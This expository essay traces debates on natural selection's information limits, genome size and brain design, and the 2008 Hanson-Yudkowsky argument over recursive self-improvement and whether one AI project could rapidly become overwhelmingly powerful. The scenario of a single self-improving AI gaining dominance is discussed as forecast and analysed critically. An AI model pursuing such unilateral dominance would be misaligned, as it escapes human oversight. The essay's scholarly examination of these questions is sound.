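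Yudkowsky put a warning at the top of the essay and advised readers not to cite his calculation. He still relied on George Williams's older arguments that species reached a limit on complexity long ago. There is no reason, for instance, to think a dog is more complex than a dinosaur. But without the calculation, nobody could say how high the limit was.

### The dispute between Worden and MacKay

The simulation also raised doubts about the published work from which Yudkowsky had taken the figure of one bit per generation. The Japanese geneticist Motoo Kimura had argued in 1961 that selection adds at most one bit in the time a population takes to double. Robert Worden reached a similar limit in his 1995 paper *A Speed Limit for Evolution* and restated it in a postscript of the same name (Worden 2022).

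Worden measures information in a species' observable traits. If half of one species has blue eyes and half has brown, while every member of another has blue, the second has one more bit. For n offspring per couple, he calculates that the long-term gain is at most about log₂(n/2) bits per generation. This limit is typically a few bits for the whole organism and a small fraction of a bit for any one part of it. He holds that sexual reproduction makes no difference, though he concedes that his mathematics was not rigorous. Wei Dai found that Worden had offered only a "powerful plausibility argument" at the step where parental genes cross over.

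The British physicist David MacKay reached a very different conclusion in 1999. In his model, a genome has G bits, each good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles in each generation and the fitter half survives. With mutation alone, the population gains about one bit per generation, as Kimura and Worden would expect. With sex, it gains on the order of √G bits, for the reason the animals above illustrate. If the human genome holds 10^8 bits, that is about 10,000 per generation.

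Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a bit. MacKay counted right answers, while Worden's limit concerns information. A puzzle by Wei Dai shows how the two can differ. Alice has to take a test of 100 true/false questions on a subject she knows nothing about. Bob has the answer key but can send her only one bit. If he sends the answer to one question, she can expect 50.5 right answers. If he tells her whether "true" or "false" is the more common answer, and she gives that answer every time, she can expect about 54, which is four more than she would get by guessing.

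Yudkowsky later suggested that Worden might still be correct, because one bit of information per generation could cancel many mutations. The speed limit could then hold, but the 25-megabyte limit on how many bases selection can keep correct would still fail. Wei Dai's population kept 95 percent of its bits correct, whereas the argument implied a maximum of 20 percent.

In his postscript, Worden calls MacKay's additive fitness "absurd". A chain of chemical reactions in a cell works only if every enzyme in it works, so fitness is more like a product than a sum, and one zero makes the product zero. He adds that the parts of an eye or a brain must fit together, and that useful variants take a long time to appear.

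He gives the example of a new sense organ that takes 40 bits to specify and raises fitness by 20 percent. Like other complex organs, it has to evolve in steps, in this case ten stages that each add four bits and raise fitness by 2 percent. At each stage, about one animal in sixteen has the right four bits by luck, and animals with those bits take around 130 generations to become half the population. All ten stages therefore take about 1,300 generations, which is a rate of about 0.03 bits per generation.

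The objection about products is weaker than it looks, because a product of positive factors ranks animals in the same order as the sum of the factors' logarithms. Removing the worst half therefore works just as well. The objection is stronger where a gene's effect depends on which other genes are present, because sex then breaks up good combinations as well as making them. Worden's ten stages also have to come one after another, like the two genes in Yudkowsky's earlier example. The oil content of maize fits MacKay's model much better, because many genes each contribute a little to it.

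### Measuring what selection puts into a genome

Settling what selection can do requires a definition of information that separates the effects of selection from those of chance. Watkins proposed one in the 2008 paper *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel*, based on a thought experiment. Alice, a geneticist, is in prison and wants to send a message to her colleague Bob. She catches wild fruit flies and breeds them for many generations, choosing the parents according to the message. Then she releases the flies, and Bob catches one and reads its genome. The most information she can send this way is the most that selection can put into a fly.

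Watkins found a limit of ln 2/u bits for short genomes, where u is the error rate. At the mammalian rate, this is about 69 million bits, or 9 megabytes, not far from Yudkowsky's figure. For very long genomes with sexual reproduction, the limit grows to the order of 1/u². Selection then biases each position only slightly, and the information is stored in the combined pattern of a huge number of positions.

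Watkins compares such genomes to error-correcting codes, which spread a message out so that scattered errors do not destroy it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had raised error correction as a loophole in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, and Yudkowsky agreed that it had never evolved. Watkins's result suggests that sexual populations might get some of the benefit without a specialized mechanism for correcting errors. But to approach the 1/u² limit, a population has to exceed about 1/(4u), which is 25 million animals at the mammalian error rate.

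Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, offer a more general definition. Imagine running a population's evolution many times with selection and many times without it. If an outcome x has probability ψ(x) with selection and φ(x) without, the information in bits is

D = Σ ψ(x) log₂[ψ(x)/φ(x)]

If chance alone would make all four letters equally likely at each of n positions, and selection always puts one particular letter at each, D is 2n bits. If a position has two possible variants and selection makes the better one turn up 60 percent of the time instead of 50, it contributes 0.029 bits, and a thousand such positions contribute 29 bits.

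They prove that a population of N individuals can gain at most kNC bits per generation. C is the cost of selection, which measures how unequally individuals reproduce, and k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents. If half the population has no offspring and the other half has twice the average, C is one bit, which is the one bit in Yudkowsky's essay. With that value of C and selection on both parents, the new limit for a sexual population of 10,000 is 20,000 bits per generation.

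A population approaches this limit only if selection on each gene is weak. If a breeder lets only the single carrier of a new variant reproduce, the variant takes over in one generation, but the gain in information is no larger than the cost of selection. When selection is very weak, the variant spreads mostly by random drift, selection only makes its spread somewhat more likely, and the gain can be up to N times the cost. Kimura and Worden got much lower limits because their models left out random drift.

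Hledík and colleagues have no general proof of how much information a population can maintain, but they calculate it for simple cases. Strong selection maintains about ln 2/u bits for each bit of cost, which again is close to Yudkowsky's figure. Weak selection can maintain up to about N/u when mutations are rare. For 10,000 mammals this is 10^12 bits, far more than the 6 × 10^9 bits a human genome can hold. In one simulation, 40 individuals with 1,000 gene positions maintained 88 bits at a cost of 0.0012 bits per generation. Under the rule for strong selection, they would have maintained fewer than two bits at that cost.

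These are upper limits, and real populations may be well below them. Hledík and colleagues calculate that humans could in theory have accumulated enough information in a million generations to fill a tenth of the genome's capacity, but they think this unlikely. Some selection is strong and therefore inefficient, and selection that changes direction undoes earlier changes. Very strong selection also removes useful variation at other genes.

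Yudkowsky counted a base as meaningful if changing it would harm the organism. In *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (2025), Peck and Waxman show that this measure can greatly overstate what selection has contributed. They consider a genome of 5 million bases that starts out random and evolves until no single change improves it. If the bases act independently, selection has to change about three-quarters of them. If the effect of every base depends on all the others, evolution stops after about 17 beneficial mutations. Any change is then harmful, so all 5 million bases count as meaningful, although nearly all are still as random as at the start.

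By Yudkowsky's own way of counting, 25 megabytes is too low for humans. Peck and Waxman report that selection preserves at least 7 percent of the human sequence, which comes to 49 megabytes at two bits per base. Hledík and colleagues put the share under detectable selection below 15 percent, so most of the genome may well be junk, as Yudkowsky believed. But the preserved parts probably hold less than two bits per base, since other sequences would often work equally well. The rest of the genome could hold a good deal of information in total, spread over positions where selection is too weak to detect.

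### Genome size and the design of the brain

In the comments on his essay, Yudkowsky drew a conclusion about AI. He wrote that a brain's complexity increases once it has grown and begun to learn, but its "core learning algorithms must still in principle be specifiable in 25 megabytes". The correction removes the basis for that number, but a weaker limit doesn't depend on any theory of selection. The inherited DNA sequence can hold at most 750 megabytes, the figure he had used in 2002, because it has three billion bases at two bits each. The 7 to 15 percent of the genome under detectable selection comes to between about 50 and 110 megabytes, and this has to specify the liver and the immune system as well as the brain. Tens of megabytes is thus a reasonable guess for the brain's innate design, but not a proven limit.

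Even 750 megabytes is far too little to list the connections between neurons in an adult human brain. There are roughly 100 trillion of them, and one bit for each would take about 12.5 terabytes, some 17,000 times what the genome can hold. Genes therefore have to specify rules by which the brain grows and learns, and experience has to supply much of the rest. The "genomic bottleneck" argument about AI training starts from the same gap.

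The genome is also an incomplete set of instructions. It does nothing without a living cell to read it, and one commenter suggested that the cell's machinery might be more complex than any genome. Genes encode most of the machinery's parts, but every embryo starts with a working egg cell, and physical laws determine how proteins fold. An engineer who wanted only the brain's learning algorithms could probably ignore most of the cell's chemistry, but nobody knows how much of it affects learning.

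This somewhat supports the feasibility claim, because it means the innate design is no larger than software people already write. At 50 bytes per line, 25 megabytes is half a million lines of code and 750 megabytes is 15 million. But even a short program can be very hard to find if no path of small improvements leads to it, as on the third switch panel.

The size of the genome is even weaker evidence for the headroom claim. Aaronson thought the 25-megabyte limit, if true, could mean either that computers should surpass the products of evolution more easily than expected, or that "25MB is enough for pretty much anything!" In the second case, a compact design could also be close to the best one.

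Worden's estimate for the brain is lower still. He assumes 100 million generations of animals with brains and a tenth of a bit per generation for brain design, which gives 10 million bits, or a little over one megabyte. The human brain grew rapidly only in the last two million years, so he concludes that the human additions are at most a few percent of the total, and that human brains mostly have more of the circuits found in other primates' brains. His numbers depend on the disputed speed limit, but MacKay's model supports a similar conclusion because its fast evolution favors changes in traits such as brain size over new machinery.

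## The 2008 debate: does a fixed search procedure explain evolution's slowness?

Yudkowsky's 2007 essays described how slowly natural selection works but not why it never became much faster. In June 2008 he proposed that it stayed slow because it improves organisms without improving itself. He argued that a machine that could redesign its own way of designing would not have this limit. Hanson replied the same day, and the two resumed the argument in November. Their posts appear in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), where "foom" means a very fast rise in the abilities of a single AI project.

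### Designs and the procedure that makes them

The June essay, *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, first appeared as "Optimization and the Singularity". In it Yudkowsky distinguishes the object level, which holds designs such as cats and butterflies, from the meta level, which is the procedure that produces them. For natural selection, that procedure is a cycle of mutation, reproduction and selection. Yudkowsky found it unsurprising that a cat is far more complicated than this cycle, because the cycle started by accident and the cat is the product of billions of years of selection.

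Most improvements at the object level do not change the meta level. Sharper claws help a cat catch mice, but they do not make its descendants' mutations any more useful. Yudkowsky called such a meta level "protected" and compared the cycle to an interpreter, software that runs other programs without being altered by them. Organisms can still improve at an accelerating rate, because one adaptation may make others possible. Nerve cells, for instance, may have allowed large moving animals to evolve by letting one side of a body signal to the other.

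Yudkowsky counted a few exceptions to evolution's fixed search procedure. Cells tied groups of genes to a common fate, DNA separated the storage of genetic information from the molecules that do the cell's work, and sex recombined the genes of two parents. Yudkowsky thought any smart programmer would come up with ideas like these in ten minutes, yet biologists use them to mark the major divisions in the history of life. Even with cells and sex, he wrote, natural selection is "still a blind idiot of a god", because a species can evolve its way to extinction.

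In his account, the human brain has a protected meta level too. Writing and science changed how people use their brains, but nobody has rebuilt the brain itself. Working out Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, did not make its discoverer reason that way. The full recursion claim is that an AI that understood and could rewrite its own source code could, by contrast, redesign every part of itself that did any designing, though its hardware and the laws of physics would stay fixed.

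If the human brain also uses a fixed procedure, then having one cannot explain why natural selection is slower than people. By Yudkowsky's account, programmers do in an afternoon what takes selection millions of years, with much the same brains as the first farmers. Their procedure is better, and they don't have to wait a generation for the result of each trial. A protected meta level could explain why natural selection did not speed up much, but not why it was slow to begin with.

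### Folding the graph

Yudkowsky described the effect of recursion with a graph. The horizontal axis shows the total optimization applied to a design, and the vertical axis shows the design's quality. While the designer stays the same, optimization is applied at a constant rate, so a graph of quality against time has the same shape. If the design is itself the designer, each improvement raises that rate. He called this folding the graph in on itself.

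His example was a laborer pushing a wheelbarrow. If the laborer moves at a constant speed, the distance covered grows linearly with time, but if his speed is proportional to the distance already covered, the distance grows exponentially.

The result depends on the shape of the original graph. Let x be the total effort so far and P(x) the quality of the design. A fixed designer adds effort at a constant rate, so x = t. A self-improving one adds effort at the rate dx/dt = P(x). Ignoring constants, this gives:

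| Quality for effort x | Growth with a fixed designer | Growth with a self-improving designer |
|---|---|---|
| ln x | ln t | slightly faster than ln t |
| √x | √t | t |
| x | t | e^t |
| e^x | e^t | infinite after a finite time |

Folding speeds up growth in every row, but growth doesn't explode in the first two. With √x, the self-improving designer makes steady progress forever. In the June essay, though, Yudkowsky wrote that a weak AI would get nowhere, like a chimpanzee told to rewrite its own brain, and in a November comment he added that the curve would be flat below a certain threshold and "foom" above it. He thought only a narrow range of curves would allow a smooth rise, but he doesn't derive that range in the essays. It may not be so narrow, since any power of x between zero and one gives growth slower than exponential.

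He also recognized that some programs gain very little from working on themselves. An optimizing compiler is a program that translates other programs into faster versions. When it is run on its own code, it produces a faster compiler. But the faster compiler still makes the same translations, so running it on itself again changes nothing. The compiler cannot produce a better method of translation. Yudkowsky offered the folded graph as an analogy, good "at best" for qualitative predictions.

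### Hanson's method: past changes in growth

Hanson preferred to start from the record of economic growth. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998), he had fitted a combination of three exponential curves to two million years of world production. Ten years later he summarized the pattern in *Economics Of The Singularity*, an article in IEEE Spectrum. He measured growth in the hunting era by population, which rose from about 10,000 to 4 million.

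| Era | Time for the economy to double | Speedup over the previous era | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | about 250,000 years | | 9 |
| Farming | about 900 years | about 250-fold | 7 |
| Industry | about 15 years | about 60-fold | 10 so far |

Each change took much less time than one doubling of the era before it. Because the industrial economy had already doubled as many times as the earlier ones, Hanson thought another change might be overdue. He forecast that the world economy would then double every week to month, but his own figures give a slower range of about three weeks (15 years divided by 250) to three months (15 years divided by 60).

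Three eras are also a very small sample from which to infer a pattern. Hanson suggested an earlier era of growing animal brains, but he called the older transitions speculative. In the debate, he estimated a 25 to 50 percent chance that the series would not continue roughly as before.

Hanson, too, expected machines to cause the next change, most likely through whole brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain and simulating it on a computer. Machines that could do most mental work would relieve the economy's permanent shortage of human labor, whether or not they could redesign themselves. Both men thought machine intelligence could bring growth far faster than any in history, but they disagreed about whether one hand-coded AI would suddenly go from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1 percent and believed Yudkowsky put it above 10 percent.

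Yudkowsky objected that the trend came from human brains running at a constant speed. He saw no reason to expect the old growth curves to hold if engineers could think a million times faster. He also thought the cause of the next transition must affect its size. A series of drugs that each added five IQ points might shorten the economy's doubling time to about seven years, but a doubling time of one month seemed to him far too long for a self-improving AI. Hanson answered that his forecast was an average over the possible next innovations, and that he had never claimed they would all have the same effect.

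### Whether the largest changes were changes in the search

In *Eliezer's Meta-level Determinism*, Hanson tried to test Yudkowsky's account against history. He read it as predicting that new optimization processes, such as natural selection and human culture, caused the largest increases in growth, followed by improvements to an existing process, such as cells, sex, writing and science, and then by object-level inventions.

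The fossil record gave this ranking little support. Hanson listed its main events as the first cells (3.8 billion years ago), thread-like bacteria (3.5), single-celled organisms with nuclei (1.8), sexual reproduction among such organisms (1.1) and multicellular animals (0.6). Perhaps two of the five were improvements to the search itself, and none was a new optimization process. This is weak evidence, as Hanson partly acknowledged by calling the record poor. The first replicating molecules left no fossils, so we can infer little about their importance from their absence from the list.

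Hanson's economic cases were stronger. The arrival of humans, farming and industry had each increased growth by broadly similar factors, although the ranking implied that the first increase should have been by far the largest. Hanson doubted that writing had caused farming, because few people could write and what they wrote did little for crops. The dates support him, since the earliest known writing is thousands of years younger than the earliest farming. He attributed farming to the slow accumulation of knowledge about plants and animals. He noted that scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places without much effect, and guessed that the decisive change for industry was the formation of networks of specialists, which required a large and dense economy.

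Hanson concluded that the ability of AI systems to change their own meta level "need not give such systems anything like the wisdom" to change it usefully. This objection applies directly to the inference that an AI with access to its own workings could improve them. A person with a complete wiring diagram of their brain, and the tools to rewire it, would still not know which connections to change.

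Yudkowsky replied that Hanson had read too much into the essay. He had not thought about farming when he wrote it. He now suggested that farming had multiplied the population and produced surpluses, which supported cities and specialists, who then invented writing. In this version, an object-level invention led to the improvement in the search. Hanson asked why, if past speedups had no particular connection with meta-level changes, anyone should expect a future meta-level change to cause one.

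A reader's comment in *[SEQ RERUN] Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism* proposed that such changes might act with a delay. Improving a search raises the rate of future discoveries, so production increases only after those discoveries accumulate. That is reasonable, but if the length of the delay is unknown, almost any sequence of events would fit the explanation.

### Slope, resources and efficiency

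Yudkowsky returned to the question in November with *Observing Optimization*, where he argued that population and production are poor measures of how fast a search is going. Suppose a new kind of wolf uses 10 percent more energy and hunts 20 percent better. It may replace the old kind. If the supply of prey is fixed, the land will then support fewer wolves, even though selection has produced a better hunter.

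Complexity is also hard to measure. Yudkowsky used an example from George Williams, a biologist who argued against the idea of evolutionary progress. The supposedly simple liver fluke swims, burrows into a snail, multiplies there in two further forms, swims out, waits on a blade of grass and matures inside a sheep. It has more life stages than a frog, and by that measure is more advanced. Yudkowsky proposed measuring how quickly a new adaptation replaces an old one when conditions change, and he expected sex to have shortened that time. But he could not say whether sex should have produced more species or fewer.

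Hanson answered that if Yudkowsky's concepts could not be connected to the historical record, he hoped they could be connected to other data. The simulations that had refuted Yudkowsky's calculation of evolution's speed limit the year before provided some evidence. In them, sexual populations kept far more good bits than asexual ones. This shows that changing the search procedure can greatly increase what selection maintains, but not that the change leads to further improvements in the procedure, which the recursion claim also requires.

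*Life's Story Continues* replaces the two levels with a finer account. Yudkowsky suggests that the speed of a search depends on three quantities:

- slope: how many better designs lie close to the current one, and how much better they are;
- resources: how much searching power is available, such as the number of animals in a population;
- efficiency: how much useful search a given amount of resources yields, which depends on the procedure.

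He guessed that natural selection's speed rises only with the logarithm of population size. The reasoning is that if the benefits of useful mutations follow an exponential distribution, the best of 100 is on average about 5.2 times as good as a typical one. The best of 10,000 is about 9.8 times as good, so a hundredfold increase in trials less than doubles the benefit of the best mutation.

Yudkowsky then went through the major transitions again. Multicellular animals opened a vast new range of designs through specialized cells, which is a matter of slope. Sex changed the search procedure and so its efficiency. Cells did not alter the basic cycle, but they created so many new possibilities that he thought their classification was a matter of taste. He also found DNA hard to classify, remarking that his abstractions were already breaking down.

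This account fits history better than the ranking Hanson had attacked, but it is much less testable. Yudkowsky gave no figures for the three quantities in any real lineage, and if all three can be adjusted freely, the account can fit nearly any pattern of fast and slow periods. Yudkowsky also conceded that little had happened at the meta level between the first sexual animals and humans, a period in which evolution went from simple creatures to apes under a nearly constant procedure. Hanson welcomed the concession and replied that the size of an innovation's effect depends on much more than how "meta" it is.

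Yudkowsky's remaining argument for recursion was that if progress can accelerate without it, progress should accelerate even more with it. He thought evolution offered few examples of recursion because an organism gets no benefit from a change that will only help its descendants adapt a thousand generations later. An improvement to the search can therefore spread only if it also brings some other benefit almost immediately. This is why biologists still argue about how sex evolved. An engineer can develop a better method without needing an immediate benefit.

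### The Believer and the Skeptic

In *Surprised by Brains*, also from November 2008, Yudkowsky wrote a dialogue between two observers who have seen the whole history of life but never an intelligence. It takes place when the first humans have just started to talk. The Believer predicts that brains sharing ideas will design complex machines a thousand times faster than natural selection, perhaps within centuries. The Skeptic finds this absurd because animal brains have existed for hundreds of millions of years, and the best thing hominids have made so far is a hand axe, which hardly compares with a dividing cell. The Skeptic also asks how brains could build anything without ribosomes, the cell's protein factories.

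The Believer's best answer is that a brain can use abstraction to examine a few designs, work out what makes them succeed and go directly to a much better one, because the quality of one design is evidence about the others. The Skeptic takes this for clairvoyance. The passage outlines a reason why thinking can replace trials, which the 2007 list of human advantages lacked. Abstraction works only where the space of designs has regularities. One commenter doubted that the space of all computer programs has enough of them for a self-improving AI. Another answered that human programmers already face that space and get good results by staying within a small, orderly part of it.

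The Skeptic also asks why chimpanzees would not keep up, given that they share 95 percent of their genes with humans and could trade with them. The Believer suggests that explaining an idea to a chimpanzee would take more effort than the chimpanzee's contribution would be worth, and that a small improvement in a brain might have disproportionate effects once ideas begin to accumulate. When asked why it would, the Believer lists several possible reasons but doesn't choose among them.

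A reader asked whether the dialogue was just a surface analogy, the kind of reasoning Yudkowsky had accused others of using. Yudkowsky agreed that it was: "If it proved anything, the debate would have just ended." He intended it to weaken the feeling that an unprecedented event must be impossible, and it does that well. But readers already know how the story ends, and someone could write an equally persuasive dialogue about a revolution that never came.

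Hanson's comment on the dialogue addressed the dispute over whether a single project would dominate. Genes hardly ever cross between species, so when early humans acquired better brains, chimpanzees could not copy them. The innovation could spread only as humans replaced other animals. Ideas, however, spread between people through imitation and conversation, so the inventors of farming and industry gained far smaller leads over their neighbors than humans had over chimpanzees. Hanson argued that to predict one dominant AI, Yudkowsky had to explain what would stop its discoveries from leaking to others.

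Yudkowsky replied that the important discoveries would be changes to a mind's design, not to its knowledge, and that a human could not install a better cortical algorithm. That explains why people might fall behind machines, but not why other AIs would. Hanson asked why, in a society with several AIs, the others would not soon have the same improvements. Software is easier to copy than a brain, so the biological case may be the wrong model. A project could still keep its methods secret, but its lead would then depend on that secrecy rather than on a barrier like the one between species.

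### Did each step toward humans cost more than the last?

The most natural objection to recursion is that each improvement in intelligence may be much harder than the one before (the ln x row in the table above). In the June essay, Yudkowsky answered that natural selection had applied "roughly constant optimization power" to human ancestors, and that successive equal steps did not seem to have required exponentially more time.

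To see what he was ruling out, suppose the path from the common ancestor with chimpanzees to modern humans had twenty equal steps and took six million years, with each step taking twice as long as the one before. The last step alone would have taken three million years, and the first ten together only about 6,000. Human evolution would have leapt ahead and then nearly stopped, which does not match the growth of hominid brains.

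But the argument needs constant selection pressure on intelligence, which constant natural selection overall does not guarantee. Selection also acts on teeth, immunity and other traits, and the share acting on brains can change. If each of six steps needed twice as much selection on brains as the last, but that share also doubled each time, from 1 percent to 32 percent, all six would take equally long. The Skeptic in Yudkowsky's dialogue hints at such a change by attributing brain growth to sexual selection, the preference of mates for certain traits. A day later, in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight . . .*, Yudkowsky guessed that language had led to politics, that politics had "increased the selection pressure for outwitting", and that sexual selection for wit had followed. The same essay maintains that background pressure was steady and that human ancestors happened on an unusually favorable slope.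 Both could be true, but if pressure on intelligence rose, the time each step took does not measure its difficulty.

The slope is a further problem, because chimpanzees had the same amount of time and did not make the same gains. If human ancestors were on a favorable stretch of the landscape, their progress is weak evidence of how the landscape continues beyond them. There is also no agreed scale for measuring equal steps of intelligence. Yudkowsky's argument is still good evidence against a universal law that made each gain in intelligence between apes and humans much harder than the last. He developed the argument further in 2013 with figures for hominid brain size.

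### Can natural selection improve its own search?

The claim of a protected meta level is partly a claim about biology. Biologists have studied the question as evolvability, the ability of organisms to produce and maintain heritable variation that selection can use. Evolvability depends on more than the mutation rate, because the way an embryo develops determines what a mutation does to the body, and development itself evolves.

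The World Economic Forum's *Could evolution be smarter than we thought?* (2016) gives limb length as an example. If separate genes control each leg, a taller animal requires several mutations, and an animal with only one longer leg is worse off. If development links the legs, one mutation can lengthen them all. This is like rewiring the second switch panel from the start of this history so that one switch flips both members of a pair. The search is still mindless, but it can now find improvements that were out of reach.

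Watson and Szathmáry (2016), in *How Can Evolution Learn?*, proposed that such links can accumulate as knowledge does in a learning system. They argued that results formally connecting evolution with learning theory might explain how evolution produces apparently intelligent designs. In a University of Southampton announcement, Watson said that natural selection is enough to produce "significant features of intelligent problem-solving", which conflicts with the description of evolution as a blind idiot.

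The obvious objection is that selection cannot favor a structure for its future benefits. Kounios, Clune and colleagues (2016) answered this objection in *Resolving the paradox of evolvability with learning theory* by comparing evolution with neural networks. These networks improve on the examples in front of them and, without foresight, often do well on new examples too, provided that the old and new examples share an underlying structure. Selection can strengthen or weaken the connections in a network of genes that regulate one another, much as learning changes the connections between neurons.

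They tested the idea in a simulation with 100 genes, 100 traits and a landscape of many peaks:

1. With each gene controlling one trait, populations soon got stuck on low peaks. None of 1,000 attempts reached either of the two highest.
2. The regulatory connections between genes were then allowed to evolve. Selection favored connections that made traits appear in combinations that had worked well together on ordinary peaks.
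3. With a highly evolved network, mutations in the same 100 genes produced different and better variants. All 1,000 attempts, from random starting points, reached a highest peak.

This was possible because fitness on the landscape came from interactions between pairs of traits, so good designs resembled one another. On a landscape with no such pattern, as on the third switch panel, the network would have had nothing to learn. The simulation shows that natural selection can improve its own search in principle, but not how often it has done so.

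*Experimental evolution of evolvability* (Barnett, Meister and Rainey, 2025) has since reported an actual case from a laboratory experiment. Lineages of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* had to switch repeatedly between two forms, one that produces cellulose and grows as a mat and one that does not. Each switch required a new mutation. A lineage that failed to switch in time went extinct, and a copy of a successful lineage replaced it.

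Over three years, one set of eight lineages went through 80 switches and more than 500 mutations. The mutations hit many genes at first but later concentrated on one. In the lineage that took over, a stretch of seven DNA letters in this gene had been duplicated. Cells read genes three letters at a time, so one extra copy of the stretch garbles the rest of the gene and turns it off. Losing the copy turns the gene on again. Repeated stretches are easy to miscopy, and errors become more frequent as the number of copies grows. The rate of such mutations in the gene rose about 10,000-fold, and extinctions fell from 26 percent of switches to 10 percent.

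Mutation in these bacteria had become biased toward the changes they were going to need. This learning was narrow, because the two forms alternated on a schedule, which made future changes predictable from past ones, and because the experimenters supplied the competition between whole lineages that rewarded fast switching. Every set would have died out early if failed lineages had not been replaced. In two other sets a cruder solution evolved: the bacteria lost working DNA repair, which raised mutation rates throughout the genome by 300-fold or more. A fourth set went extinct.

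How much of this happens in nature remains unclear. Wagner (2022) notes that selection for evolvability alone is indirect and weaker than selection for immediate fitness, but argues that mutations improving both at once may not be rare. Pélabon, Agudelo-Cantero and colleagues (2025), in *Evolvability*, review changes on every scale, from sex and multicellularity to the jaws of cichlid fish, which may have been able to diversify once the upper and lower throat jaws began to move independently. They also report that research has revealed little about how developmental processes themselves evolve under selection. Development can also narrow the search. The number of neck vertebrae varies freely among birds, but nearly all mammals have seven, however long the neck, probably because mutations that change the number do harm elsewhere in the body.

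So the meta level was less protected from change than Yudkowsky supposed. A gene that raises its own mutation rate changes the cycle of mutation and selection on any definition. Yudkowsky could reply that linked limbs and regulatory networks change only the slope, not the cycle, but he had counted DNA as a possible change to the meta level because it reshaped the available designs, and they do the same.

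This weakens the contrast behind the recursion claim. If natural selection has been improving its own search since early in the history of life, some recursion is compatible with billions of years of slow progress. A defender can answer that the feedback was weak because selection could favor better search methods only through their side effects on survival, while a designer can improve them deliberately. That is a fair answer, but it makes the claim depend on how much deliberate work on search methods yields, rather than on recursion alone. Evolution involved no such work, so its history cannot show how much it yields, and better evidence became available only after people began using AI to improve AI.

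## How far could a designed mind surpass the brain? The claims of 2008 to 2011

A machine that redesigns itself won't get far if its starting design is already close to the best possible. An intelligence explosion therefore also depends on the headroom claim, that much better minds than ours are possible. Yudkowsky made his fullest case for it in December 2008, near the end of the blog debate. He and Hanson argued about it again in June 2011, before an audience at the New York trading firm Jane Street.

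### The premises

Yudkowsky never numbered his premises. Most of them appear in *True Sources of Disagreement*, on pages 361 and 362 of the collected debate, and the rest in posts and comments from the same weeks:

1. Natural selection is a weak designer that cannot plan ahead. This is a fact about evolution, although selection can adjust existing traits faster than Yudkowsky's formulas suggest.
2. General intelligence is recent. Yudkowsky dated the split between the human and chimpanzee lines to about five million years ago, and abstract reasoning came late even after that. This is also a fact about evolution.
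3. Neurons are slow. They fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a processor of 2008 ran at two billion cycles a second. The speeds are facts, but how much they matter depends on how a mind has to work, which nobody knew.
4. Evolved designs carry baggage from their history, such as the backward retina. This is a fact about many organs, but it is a guess that such baggage spoils the way the brain learns.
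5. Far better designs for learning and thinking exist, and someone can find them. This is a guess about the space of possible minds.

Yudkowsky concluded that the brain's software is probably no "closer to the limits of the possible than its hardware". Physics sets a limit for hardware, the speed of light, and nerve signals travel at less than a millionth of it. Nobody knows of a comparable limit for software, so the brain's shortfall there can't be measured.

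He also gave a variant of his 2002 argument about the first species able to ask such questions. If a smaller change to a chimpanzee had been enough to produce a technological civilization, he argued, its members would be having the same debate at a lower level of intelligence.

Hanson granted on page 399 that evolution's stupidity suggests "there are substantial architectural improvements to be found", but he denied that it shows how easily anyone could find them. Yudkowsky answered that a designer could get past the human level just by correcting visible flaws. He argued that scientists spend very little of their mental effort on key insights and much of it on red herrings and silly ideas, and he expected at least a thousandfold speedup from removing the waste. Hanson replied that he could see that a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car. The thousandfold figure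 is also questionable, because scientists often learn that an idea was a red herring only by pursuing it.

### Slow neurons and the 1996 desktop

Yudkowsky's boldest estimate is in a comment on a post about manufacturing. In 1988 Moravec had forecast that the supercomputers of 2008 would have as much computing power as a human brain. Yudkowsky thought the forecast of computer speed was about right but suspected that a mind needed far less computing power. On page 257 he suggested that a mind roughly comparable to a human's could run on a desktop computer of 2008, "or maybe even a desktop computer from 1996". He added that a superintelligent designer could probably manage with something substantially smaller. He called this a rough estimate with "no real numbers behind it".

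If each of the brain's 100 trillion connections carries one signal a second, the brain performs about 100 trillion operations a second. A desktop computer could do some tens of billions in 2008 and perhaps a hundred million in 1996. For the estimate to be right, a well-designed mind would have to get by with less than a thousandth of the brain's operations on the 2008 machine and about a millionth on the 1996 one. It would also have to store what it knows, and a typical hard disk of 1996 held one or two gigabytes, enough for the plain text of one or two thousand books.

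Yudkowsky expected such savings mainly because neurons are slow. At 200 firings a second, neurons can complete only about 100 steps in a row during any half-second task, such as recognizing a face. The brain makes up for this by using billions of cells at once. On page 266 he guessed that most of this parallel work is looking up stored results, which a faster machine could avoid. If he was wrong and the brain needs every signal, that half second involves about 50 trillion operations. A two-gigahertz processor handling one per cycle would take seven hours.

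Even a mind designed no better than the brain would benefit from speed, given enough parallel hardware. If it ran a million times faster, it would experience a year in about 31 seconds and the 2,400 years since Socrates in about 21 hours. Yudkowsky gave the latter figure as eight hours. Brains also have to fit through a birth canal and run on about 20 watts, limits that do not apply to a machine. Hanson did not dispute the advantages of silicon, but he pointed out that every competing AI team would have them.

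### Errors in human reasoning

At Jane Street, Yudkowsky called the human brain "a completely crap design" and cited the Wason selection task, a psychology puzzle. Four cards show 4, 7, A and K, and each has a number on one side and a letter on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule that a card with an even number has a vowel on its other side. The answer is the 4 and the K, but most people leave out the K.

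Hanson replied that any mind has to trade accuracy against speed and use of resources, and that such errors may do little harm in ordinary decisions. The puzzle gives him some support. When the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over a certain age, most people correctly check the beer drinker and the underage customer, although the logic is the same as in the abstract version. Human reasoning seems to work better on familiar problems than on abstract ones. This is still a weakness in a scientist, and a designer might be able to remove it.

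### Learning from less evidence

Yudkowsky also expected a well-designed mind to need less sensory data than a human, an idea he illustrated in his May 2008 short story *That Alien Message*. In the story, humanity receives a signal from space at one bit per second. After about five hours, people notice that each group of 32 bits closely resembles both the next group and the one 512 places later, as neighboring points in a picture would. According to *[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message*, the lesson is that even Einstein used evidence very inefficiently, and that a large enough team could work out something like Galileo's law of falling bodies from one or two frames.

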